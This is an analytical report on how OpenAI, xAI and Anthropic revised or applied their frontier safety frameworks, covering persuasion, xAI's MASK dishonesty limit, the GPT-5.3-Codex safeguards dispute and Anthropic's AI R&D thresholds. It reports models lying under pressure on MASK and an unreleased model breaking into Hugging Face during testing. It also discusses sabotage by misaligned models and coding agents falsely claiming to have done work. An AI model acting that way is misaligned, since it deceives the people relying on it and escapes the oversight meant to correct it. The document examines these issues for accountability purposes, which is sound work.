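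Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected other reactions for Fortune magazine. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe interpreted the change as OpenAI no longer treating persuasion as a core risk and instead leaving it to regulators, society or the company's ordinary usage rules. He said its effect on politics remained to be seen. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI found the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than weapons or hacking. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues".

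He offered no evidence, but OpenAI did have a commercial incentive. Persuasive writing is part of what it sells, to marketers and to anyone drafting a difficult letter, and a filter can hardly distinguish a persuasive advertisement from a persuasive lie. If a model had reached High for persuasion, OpenAI would have had to make it less convincing for everybody or restrict who could use it, and either would have hurt the general chatbot that brought in most of its money. But no model was known to be near High, which meant being as persuasive as someone able to change the course of a country. OpenAI had rated deep research Medium, about as persuasive as an ordinary newspaper opinion piece.

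In a February 2025 paper on deep research, OpenAI wrote that while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion, "we are only deploying this model in ChatGPT, and not the API", as quoted in All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API*. The API is how other businesses build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI then corrected the paper, telling the press that the persuasion work had nothing to do with the API decision, according to an update to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*. If the first version was accurate, concern about persuasion was holding back a product seven weeks before OpenAI removed the persuasion category. Otherwise, there is no sign that the category ever cost OpenAI a sale.

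### What has happened to persuasion since

A version of the persuasion category returned in May 2026 in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties. The new category covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. The framework sets three tiers of risk for cyberattack, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, so OpenAI still has no persuasion threshold. OpenAI called its approach to manipulation exploratory and repeated its view that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before release.

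*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) gives some support to OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and rely on behavioural rules. The study asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, which suggests that OpenAI's rules work for the worst material. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without being tricked. Google DeepMind is the only one of the three companies that tracks manipulation in its main safety framework, so tracking the risk evidently does not guarantee restraint.

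However, the experiment measured willingness rather than ability, which the old category measured. A propagandist can avoid extreme subjects and ask for a thousand friendly messages about a tax proposal, each harmless by itself. A model has no obvious reason to refuse, so the danger depends on how persuasive the messages are and whether OpenAI notices the account sending them. OpenAI's monitoring addresses detection, but the company stopped publishing a rating for persuasiveness in 2025, so outside researchers now have to find out for themselves whether its models have approached the old High level.

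### Testing fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on selected examples, can bring out abilities that prompting misses. OpenAI (2023) therefore promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" as well as its ordinary models. In version 2, OpenAI promises tests that match the access an attacker would have, and mentions fine-tuning only for models whose weights it will release.

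Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. "Quietly" is fair, because the change log in version 2 lists more detail on testing methods and omits the narrower promise. But Stein-Perlman says that OpenAI had ignored the original pledge. If so, the rewrite matched the text to what the company was already doing. OpenAI still promises to test a variant of each model that almost never refuses, and to reassess an existing model when it starts offering fine-tuning for it. The remaining gap is that someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model freely, and OpenAI relies on its security to prevent such a theft.

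The rewrite saved OpenAI time. In 2023 it had also promised to repeat its tests during training, including whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled. Under version 2 it tests before release, and earlier only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. It justified the new emphasis on automated tests on the grounds that it could now release better models more often. Faster testing helps in every domain, so this looks like an effect of competition in general and is not evidence about the value of any one capability.

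OpenAI's 2023 framework called for safety drills at least once a year, in which staff would rehearse emergencies and learn to withstand "the pressures of our business or our culture". In Version 2, OpenAI gives these drills lower priority because it considers continuous testing of safeguards more durable. Such testing may well catch more faults, but it does not give staff practice in deciding to stop a profitable launch.

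### What OpenAI kept and tightened

Cybersecurity is the hardest category to explain as a retreat for commercial reasons. It is lucrative and closely tied to coding, yet OpenAI kept it, lowered its Critical threshold and added new duties at the High threshold. OpenAI also used its criteria to move nuclear and radiological weapons, from which it earns nothing, to the research list. It argued that nobody can properly study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting and that obtaining fissile material is itself a barrier. Even Mowshowitz accepted this change.

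OpenAI added a requirement that if a model rated High in cybersecurity is in large-scale use inside the company, it must have safeguards in case the model itself is misaligned. It also extended the framework to powerful agents that it never releases. Stein-Perlman thought this was much better than the old text, which had dealt with misalignment in a single vague sentence. The new requirement restricts internal use, where a commercially minded company would be most reluctant to accept limits.

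OpenAI also has a selfish reason to be strict here, because an agent that can break into well-defended systems is a danger to the company running it. Both versions name OpenAI's own infrastructure among the targets of a model at the Critical level. Mowshowitz wrote that every precaution in version 2 made good business sense, and that he saw nothing he would read as "this is bad business but we are doing it anyway".

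The new duty also proved hard to carry out. In July 2026, when OpenAI was treating its model GPT-5.6 as High for cyber, experts argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) that some of the safeguards that should follow from that rating were missing. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI made closer monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs only after the break-in. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing those runs need, and it is the sort of expensive precaution that Mowshowitz could not find in the April 2025 text.

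## Two coding models released despite a stated limit

A company can publish a strict rule and then decide, once a product is ready, that the rule does not prevent its release. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, released a coding model that scored far outside a limit xAI had published about a week earlier. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it treated as High for cybersecurity, and critics accused the company of skipping safeguards that its Preparedness Framework attaches to that rating. Both companies gave their reasons in the models' system cards, so outsiders can compare each promise with the decision that followed.

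### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, covers malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control it has one numerical condition: a system is fit to deploy if its "dishonesty rate" is below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of whether a model states what it believes when something pushes it to lie.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the procedure for MASK, which has 1,000 questions. Testers first put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. In an invented example, they might tell it to act as press officer for a businessman convicted of fraud, then have a journalist ask whether he has a criminal record. Next they ask about the same fact in a separate conversation, without the pressure, to find out what the model believes. The model has lied if it consistently reports the conviction when asked neutrally but denied it to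 the journalist.

The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which this happens. A model has not lied if it is sincerely mistaken, dodges the journalist's question, or gives different neutral answers each time. A score of 50% therefore means the model contradicted its own beliefs on half the questions, and a model that did so on 499 of them would still pass.

The test may also measure the wrong thing. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". This objection has some merit, because a model that lies when told to play a client's press officer may never deceive its own developers to pursue its own aims. If so, a bad score is weak evidence of danger, but xAI also had no working threshold for loss of control, because its only numerical threshold was based on MASK.

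xAI set a number for biology and chemistry too. A system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests from a list of restricted questions. The two limits measure different things, so they don't show that xAI was ten times stricter about weapons than about lying. For cyberattack it set no number and relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests, on the grounds that outside testers had found them less skilled than a human professional.

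### A score of 71.9%

xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1 on August 28, eight days after the date on its framework, and at first offered it free through seven coding tools, including GitHub Copilot and Cursor, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Code Fast 1*. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the model's dishonesty rate on MASK is 71.9%. Grok 4, the company's main model at the time, had scored 43%.

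xAI suggested a partial cause, which was that it had trained the model to answer every request that did not clearly express a prohibited intention. It then explained why the score didn't trouble it. The model was for writing code with the help of tools, and xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant, so the results did not "currently pose serious concerns".

xAI judged the score harmless and never mentioned the limit in the card, although the published limit covers "system deployment" with no exception for any type of product. This had the same effect as an exemption, but xAI did not have to defend one. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, summarises this as a claim that the threshold did not apply to a coding model, which is not quite what xAI claimed.

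xAI also weakened its own reason in the same card. It acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and said this was why it ran most of the safety tests it had run on Grok 4.

A stronger argument was that Grok Code Fast 1 was much less capable than Grok 4, since loss of control depends on what a model can do as well as on whether it lies. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 22.5% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench test, against 43% for Grok 4. xAI did cite this lower capability when it rated the overall risk low, but its honesty limit did not depend on capability.

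xAI's framework did allow for exceptions. xAI wrote that for a "particular modality and/or type of release", the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. A coding model could count as a type of release, but xAI did not invoke this exception for Grok Code Fast 1. The example in the framework was also quite different, a model with risky cyber skills that xAI would release only to trusted defenders.

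Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts as an agent. A coding agent that lies may have already changed the files, in addition to misleading the reader as a chatbot would. Programmers also need honesty in their everyday work, to know whether the agent ran the tests it reports running. xAI seems to have come to agree, since its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), for a later model built largely for coding, includes a test of whether the agent claims to have done work it never did.

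### What became of the limit

xAI broke the rule with at least one model besides Grok Code Fast 1. The table shows the dishonesty rates xAI published over the following year. Only the results up to November 2025 come from the test as the framework first described it.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
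| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67%, regraded | Limit withdrawn |
| Grok 4.6 | Later in 2026 | 1.90%, regraded | Limit withdrawn |

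Grok 4 Fast is the hardest case to explain by coding revenue, because it was a general-purpose model. xAI released it with a mode that lied on 63% of the questions. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI again didn't mention the limit and again judged the risk low. It also reported that adding a short instruction to answer truthfully would cut the rate to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. xAI's framework had promised such an instruction, but the card is inconsistent about whether xAI used one. In one passage xAI writes that it implemented this measure, and in another that the system prompt it deployed (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation) contained no such instruction.

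Two months later, Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, passing by one point. Such a narrow pass looks suspicious, and it is statistically indistinguishable from a fail, because the sampling error near 50% on a 1,000-question test is about 1.6 points. Still, a limit is supposed to make a company work on a model until it passes. xAI reported that training Grok 4.1 to be honest had reduced its lying, though both versions of Grok 4.1 still lied more than Grok 4.

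xAI had to rewrite its framework by the end of 2025 to comply with California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, kept both the honesty limit that two of xAI's models had broken and the escape clause, although xAI could have dropped or qualified the limit. The law therefore made the limit enforceable against later releases, but it came too late to cover the original launch of Grok Code Fast 1.

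The next model improved sharply. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on a modified version of MASK, compared with 43% for Grok 4. But 43% is also Grok 4's score on the original version, so some of the improvement could come from the change to the test.

xAI then dropped the limit. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, doesn't mention MASK or set any numerical limits. xAI now decides whether a risk is acceptable partly by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Two weeks after the framework took effect, the card for Grok 4.5 described the honesty score as a release indicator, not a pass-or-fail result.

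xAI's honesty rule no longer has a numerical limit, so outsiders can't catch the company breaking it. But xAI dropped its limit of 1 in 20 for biology and chemistry at the same time, which it would have had no reason to do just to make room for its coding products. The change therefore looks like a general retreat from commitments that outsiders can check.

xAI also changed how it grades the test. Under the new method, a response no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. In the invented example, a model that was plainly acting the part of the press officer would now pass. The change is reasonable, and it hints at the most charitable explanation of the 71.9%: xAI had trained Grok Code Fast 1 to do what users asked, and what many MASK questions ask for is a performance. xAI has not given a regraded score for that model in the cards for Grok 4.5 or 4.6, so nobody outside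 can tell how many of its lies would remain.

### What OpenAI's framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's case involves a more complicated rule. In early February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable coding agent. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the first launch OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity.

OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex three kinds of hacking test: professional puzzles that involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems, a set of real flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.2-Codex, for instance, had not been consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. OpenAI regarded passing as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, since the simulated networks had no active defenders, and wrote that it had no definitive evidence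 that the model reached the threshold. It applied the rating anyway because it could not rule out that the model did.

That was a cautious decision about a valuable product, and OpenAI announced that it was "activating the associated safeguards". The dispute is over which safeguards those were. OpenAI's framework requires protection against theft and misuse for a model rated High in cybersecurity. If the company uses the model internally at large scale, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment.

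In the system card, OpenAI added the condition that the extra safeguards are needed only when a model has both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

| Where OpenAI wrote it | What it wrote |
|---|---|
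| Framework, safeguards for High cyber | Requires misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| Framework, description of the cyber risk | A model that could get round OpenAI's controls is dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Framework, entry on long-range autonomy | If a model is High in any tracked category, require a report on misalignment safeguards |
| System card, February 2026 | High cyber capability calls for misalignment safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

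OpenAI took the phrase "in conjunction with" from its description of the danger and applied it to the requirement. The text gives some support for this. The requirements are listed under the heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a particular risk. The only cyber risk in the table that involves a misaligned model is the one that mentions autonomy.

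However, the wording of the requirement favours the critics, because its only stated condition is large-scale internal use, not autonomy. OpenAI had also dealt with autonomous models separately, in the entry that covers every tracked category. If the cyber requirement applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that entry, and OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to give cyber a misalignment requirement that biology and AI self-improvement lack. Stein-Perlman had already read the requirement the way the critics do in 2025, well before anyone had a stake in this dispute.

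### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

Within days of the release, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore Senate Bill 53. It argued that OpenAI had rated the model High without putting the misalignment safeguards in place. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

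OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify the meaning. According to OpenAI, the safeguards were not required because GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI seemed to be claiming ambiguity because it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, and Mowshowitz also found the language unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

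The group argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on stand-in tests.

OpenAI assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex was High for cyber because it could not rule this out, but when it could not measure the model's autonomy properly, it assumed that the model lacked it. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out that the model could automate cyber operations from end to end. OpenAI could answer that its simulated networks were easier than real targets, and that a long attack may also require skills such as deceiving employees. Even so, a company applying the same caution to both questions would have put the safeguards in place.

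No penalty had become public by Nolan's February 10 report. The California Attorney General's office told her it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Some weeks later, Gallagher wrote that AI companies were not following their own rules and that "no one is making them". The complaint led to no public ruling on what the framework required. An undisclosed investigation could have been under way, so the lack of a public penalty does not show that OpenAI complied.

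Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company may choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding a sentence about autonomy to its framework in January.

Fortune recalled the February complaint in July 2026, when the Hugging Face break-in renewed the dispute over the same requirement. The model that broke in was not GPT-5.3-Codex, and nothing links the February decision to the break-in. But the safeguards are meant for this kind of incident, in which a capable model does damage from inside the company.

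### What is known about motive

Both companies had a commercial interest in releasing their models. Nolan describes GPT-5.3-Codex as part of OpenAI's effort to reclaim its lead in AI coding, the most lucrative use of these models. xAI was trying to enter the same market and offered its model for free to get programmers to try it. Each company also settled the question in its own favour, in a document it published with the product.

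Obeying the rule, though, would probably have taken xAI little effort. The truthfulness instruction cut the lying rate of Grok 4 Fast, in its reasoning mode, by more than half. A similar effect on Grok Code Fast 1, which also reasons before answering, would have lowered its rate from 71.9% to about 32%. The two models differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that xAI could have tried to meet its limit by adding a one-sentence instruction and testing again. A company under intense commercial pressure would take such an easy fix if it thought the rule mattered. Carelessness about its own framework explains the release at least as well as commercial pressure does, and it also explains the release of Grok 4 Fast, which was not a coding product. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the people who approved the launch compared the score with the limit.

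Complying would have been a bigger burden for OpenAI, mainly on its internal work rather than its sales. The disputed safeguards applied to its own large-scale use of the model, so OpenAI could have sold GPT-5.3-Codex to customers while restricting it in-house until the safeguards were ready. It would have had to either do without its best coding agent in its own work or spend computing and staff time monitoring it. The expensive monitoring of training runs that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of the resources needed, though it covers a different activity.

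Anyone arguing that OpenAI acted in bad faith also has to explain why it rated the model High when, by its own account, the evidence did not require it to. If OpenAI had wanted to avoid the safeguards, withholding the rating would have been easier than reinterpreting the rule, and would have avoided the misuse safeguards too. OpenAI may have been willing to restrict customers but reluctant to restrict its own staff, or it may always have intended the requirement to depend on autonomy and worded it badly. Drafting notes from 2025 could show which explanation is right. Without them, the earliest evidence of the narrower reading is the system card for the model that benefited from it.

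## Thresholds for AI that does AI research

Like the disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, restrictions on AI research ability burden a developer's own staff more than its customers. Anthropic is a useful example because it logs each change to its policy. It introduced an AI research threshold in October 2024 and has revised it four times since. Most of the revisions made the threshold harder to reach, and they came while Anthropic's models were getting closer to it.

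A company could leave a record like this by moving its thresholds whenever a product approached them, or by writing its first thresholds early, finding that they described the wrong dangers, and correcting them.

### From self-copying to research

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, had no threshold for AI research, but it had one for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to spread to new computers and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic tested for this with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Stronger safeguards would have been required automatically for any model that reached the threshold.

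In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" but kept the capability level the same. A model that reached it would now trigger more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would no longer require the safeguards themselves. In the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that it chose the original level to have some threshold in place while it learned what the dangers were, and later concluded that this much autonomy did not call for ASL-3.

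Anthropic also admitted in October 2024 that it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy with tests it believed were better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. OpenAI later defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex in a similar way, by calling its own wording ambiguous.

Version 2.0 was also stricter in adding the first AI research threshold, for models that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic reasoned that such models could bring rapid and unpredictable progress that outpaced its ability to evaluate the risks. Instead of relying on tests fixed in advance, the company would also have to make a positive case that each model was far enough from every threshold, so doubt would count against the model.

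In March 2025 Anthropic split the AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined gain from more computing power and better algorithms. Anthropic described these as parts of the existing threshold, so the split did not make either ability harder to establish, but it let the company respond to each differently. At AI R&D-4 Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own aims and explaining how the company had reduced them. The strictest security requirements applied at AI R&D-5.

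### The survey behind the Opus 4.6 decision

Anthropic's models were approaching the lower level, AI R&D-4, by the end of 2025. When the company launched Claude Opus 4.5, it wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that level with confidence. It promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. On February 10, 2026, it published the first report under that promise, for Claude Opus 4.6, and announced that the model did not cross AI R&D-4. It called this judgement "more subjective than we would like".

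The subjectivity came from a shortage of usable tests. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations for them to measure how capable it was. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

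Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic's reviewers at METR, who had seen private summaries of these conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. They still objected that it had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form.

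METR also objected to how Anthropic had designed the survey. The lowest probability a respondent could choose was "<50%", so someone who saw a 45% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher gave the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, the next safety level. In one table, Anthropic asked them about abilities that "we don't expect to see". This wording was not neutral, because it showed respondents which answer the company expected.

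The original version of METR's review (2026) also reported that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had wrongly counted the missing answer as a "no". The accurate result, after follow-up, was 15 staff who put the chance below half and one who had not answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error.

Despite all this, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use that had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. To its credit, Anthropic let this criticism appear without redactions, though it could have vetoed publication of the review.

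The episode is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than it first appears, because declaring AI R&D-4 crossed would have added few formal requirements. Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case about misalignment, but the sabotage report it published anyway covered much of the same ground. ASL-3 security had been in place since May 2025. Staff who read "ASL-4" at the top of their survey may still have believed that the consequences would be much greater.

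### Version 3.0 removes the lower level

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), dated February 24, drops the AI R&D-4 threshold. The one remaining AI R&D threshold covers models that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed it if the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. GovAI points out that the company had previously defined AI R&D-5 this way.

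This was the largest increase in the bar. Anthropic had spent the winter struggling to show that a model could not do a junior researcher's job, and after February 24 no threshold depended on whether it could. Anthropic also dropped the requirement to write an affirmative case. It now recommends that the industry produce a "strong argument" for safety at the AI research threshold, but it does not promise to produce one regardless of what others do.

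The rewrite was probably less of a reaction to the Opus 4.6 decision than its timing suggests. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, says he began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before that decision. Anthropic also added a category for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, originally called "high-stakes sabotage". It covers models that the company relies on heavily and that could plausibly tamper with their successors or with safety research. In 2025 Anthropic described the danger at AI R&D-4 in much the same terms, as sabotage from inside the company. Part of the lower level therefore remains under another name, with a duty to report on the risk instead of the affirmative case.

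For biology, by contrast, Anthropic kept a lower and a higher threshold in the rewrite and promised safeguards on use at both. In the AI research entry, it acknowledged that it might be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter consequences. AI R&D-4 had been an earlier threshold with lighter consequences, and Anthropic has not replaced it in any version up to 3.4.

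Reaching the new threshold still commits Anthropic to running ambitious research projects on security, keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI systems to check them for threats, testing its models' behaviour systematically, and producing risk reports with outside review. Most of these measures would let Anthropic watch its research more closely, but none requires it to slow that research.

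### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Karnofsky describes Anthropic's old commitment to pause as only "implied", and the policy had always contained an escape clause for when rivals were being reckless. But the company had encouraged people to take the promise seriously. The policy's changelog for version 2.0 refers to "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

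Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He says the promise affected decisions inside the company. People there generally understood that a model reaching AI R&D-5, or the higher of the two biological thresholds, would oblige Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. The leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting models so much that the effect would be similar.

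Finding that a model had crossed either threshold could thus have done the company extreme damage, with little public benefit in Karnofsky's view. This caused the "enormous amount of pressure" he reported, which he also felt when the company judged whether its safeguards were on track. He does not think the pressure led to any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to stop working under it.

His testimony gives little support to the idea that lucrative capabilities get special treatment, because he names the biological threshold alongside the AI research one, and nobody expects Anthropic to earn much from helping a weapons programme. The pressure came from the cost of a pause, which is the same whichever threshold triggers it.

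Karnofsky gives several reasons for dropping the promise. He thinks some rivals close behind Anthropic would treat its pause as an opportunity. He also expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot yet convince anyone else that they are dangerous. A company that paused on entering that zone would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances but doubts that anyone can specify them in advance.

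He also found that goals only motivate people who can see how to reach them. Anthropic's staff worked hard on filters against biological misuse because the target was difficult but achievable. For the security required at the higher levels, they could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline would not arrive soon. Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, is supposed to restore the motivation that comes from difficult but achievable targets. The company grades its own progress on the goals and can change them.

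In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic says it could also have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance would be easy. It rejected this option because it thought it would undermine the spirit of the policy. The option would have appealed to a company trying to hide its leniency, since few outsiders would have noticed. Anthropic instead publicly abandoned a popular promise and accepted the criticism.

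### What outsiders made of the change

GovAI's researchers began with a negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They reasoned that Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which by its own account would take away its ability to influence AI safety. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could openly drop the promise and publish more about its risks. GovAI preferred the third choice, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

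GovAI still had serious reservations. It argued that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report admitting to high risk will draw less attention than a broken promise would have. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without becoming more transparent in return. If the obstacle to caution is that rivals will not join in, as Anthropic argues, it should be lobbying hard for rules that bind everyone, and GovAI judged that Anthropic's efforts fell short of this.

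In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and found it especially out of line with his own view of the risks in automated research. He expected Anthropic to do mostly what it believed was right, since he thinks the company cares about the safety of its models, but he objected that the text would not bind the company if its beliefs changed.

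Karnofsky may be right that no leading company would pause alone, but his claim becomes more likely to be true once the company with the strongest reputation for safety has adopted it as policy. His evidence about pressure does not depend on that claim, and it leads to the prediction that if the threat of a pause distorted Anthropic's judgement, the company should have become more willing to report bad news after February 2026.

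### Two clarifications that raised the bar

Anthropic changed the AI research threshold again within six weeks, after readers asked what it meant to compress two years of progress into one. The phrase could mean that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast, or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), dated April 2.

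An example in the policy shows how far apart the two are. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Over two normal years, it grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. To double the rate of progress, AI developers would have to achieve that two-year growth in one year.

If computing power still only triples, because chip factories cannot simply speed up, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Doubling every researcher's output would probably fall well short of this, since researchers also wait for experiments to run and the easier discoveries come first. Anthropic itself says that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

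Anthropic called the change a clarification, and its reading is the more natural one. Still, the company resolved an ambiguity in favour of the test that is harder for a model to meet, which makes the threshold more lenient for the company. Version 3.1 also added the second way to cross the threshold, by replacing Anthropic's whole research staff. This second test adds little, because a company with such models would probably have doubled its progress already.

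The July revision, version 3.4, changed how the threshold treats steady progress. If chip shortages would have halved the speed of AI progress but AI tools made up the difference, AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened without it. Under version 3.1, Anthropic could well have had to treat the threshold as crossed. Version 3.4 requires progress to be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, as well as double the expected rate, so steady progress no longer counts. Anthropic also now asks whether the trend "seems likely" to lead to greater acceleration, where it previously asked whether it "could".

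Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is not a sign of it. That is reasonable if speed is the only danger. But in the imagined case, half of all progress would depend on AI systems, and a misaligned model with that much influence over its successors could do harm at any speed. Anthropic has to deal with that danger under its category for misaligned models.

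| Version | What a model had to do | What would follow | Was it harder to reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Replicate and adapt autonomously | Stronger safeguards | First version |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Reach the same autonomy level, now a checkpoint | More tests and preparation | No, but the consequence was weaker |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Significantly advance AI development | Stronger safeguards | New threshold |
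| 2.1, March 2025 | Replace an entry-level researcher, or dramatically speed up effective scaling | An affirmative case at the lower level, heavier security at the higher | About the same |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compress two years of progress into one | Security research, monitoring and reports | Yes, because the lower level was gone |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Double overall AI progress, or replace all research staff | The same | Yes, compared with the productivity reading |
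| 3.4, July 2026 | Also double the fastest earlier rate of progress, or replace all research staff | The same | Yes |

Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get outside review of any heavily redacted risk reports. It must also hold back development in certain situations, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors. Raising the threshold postpones both duties.

### Where the 2026 models stand

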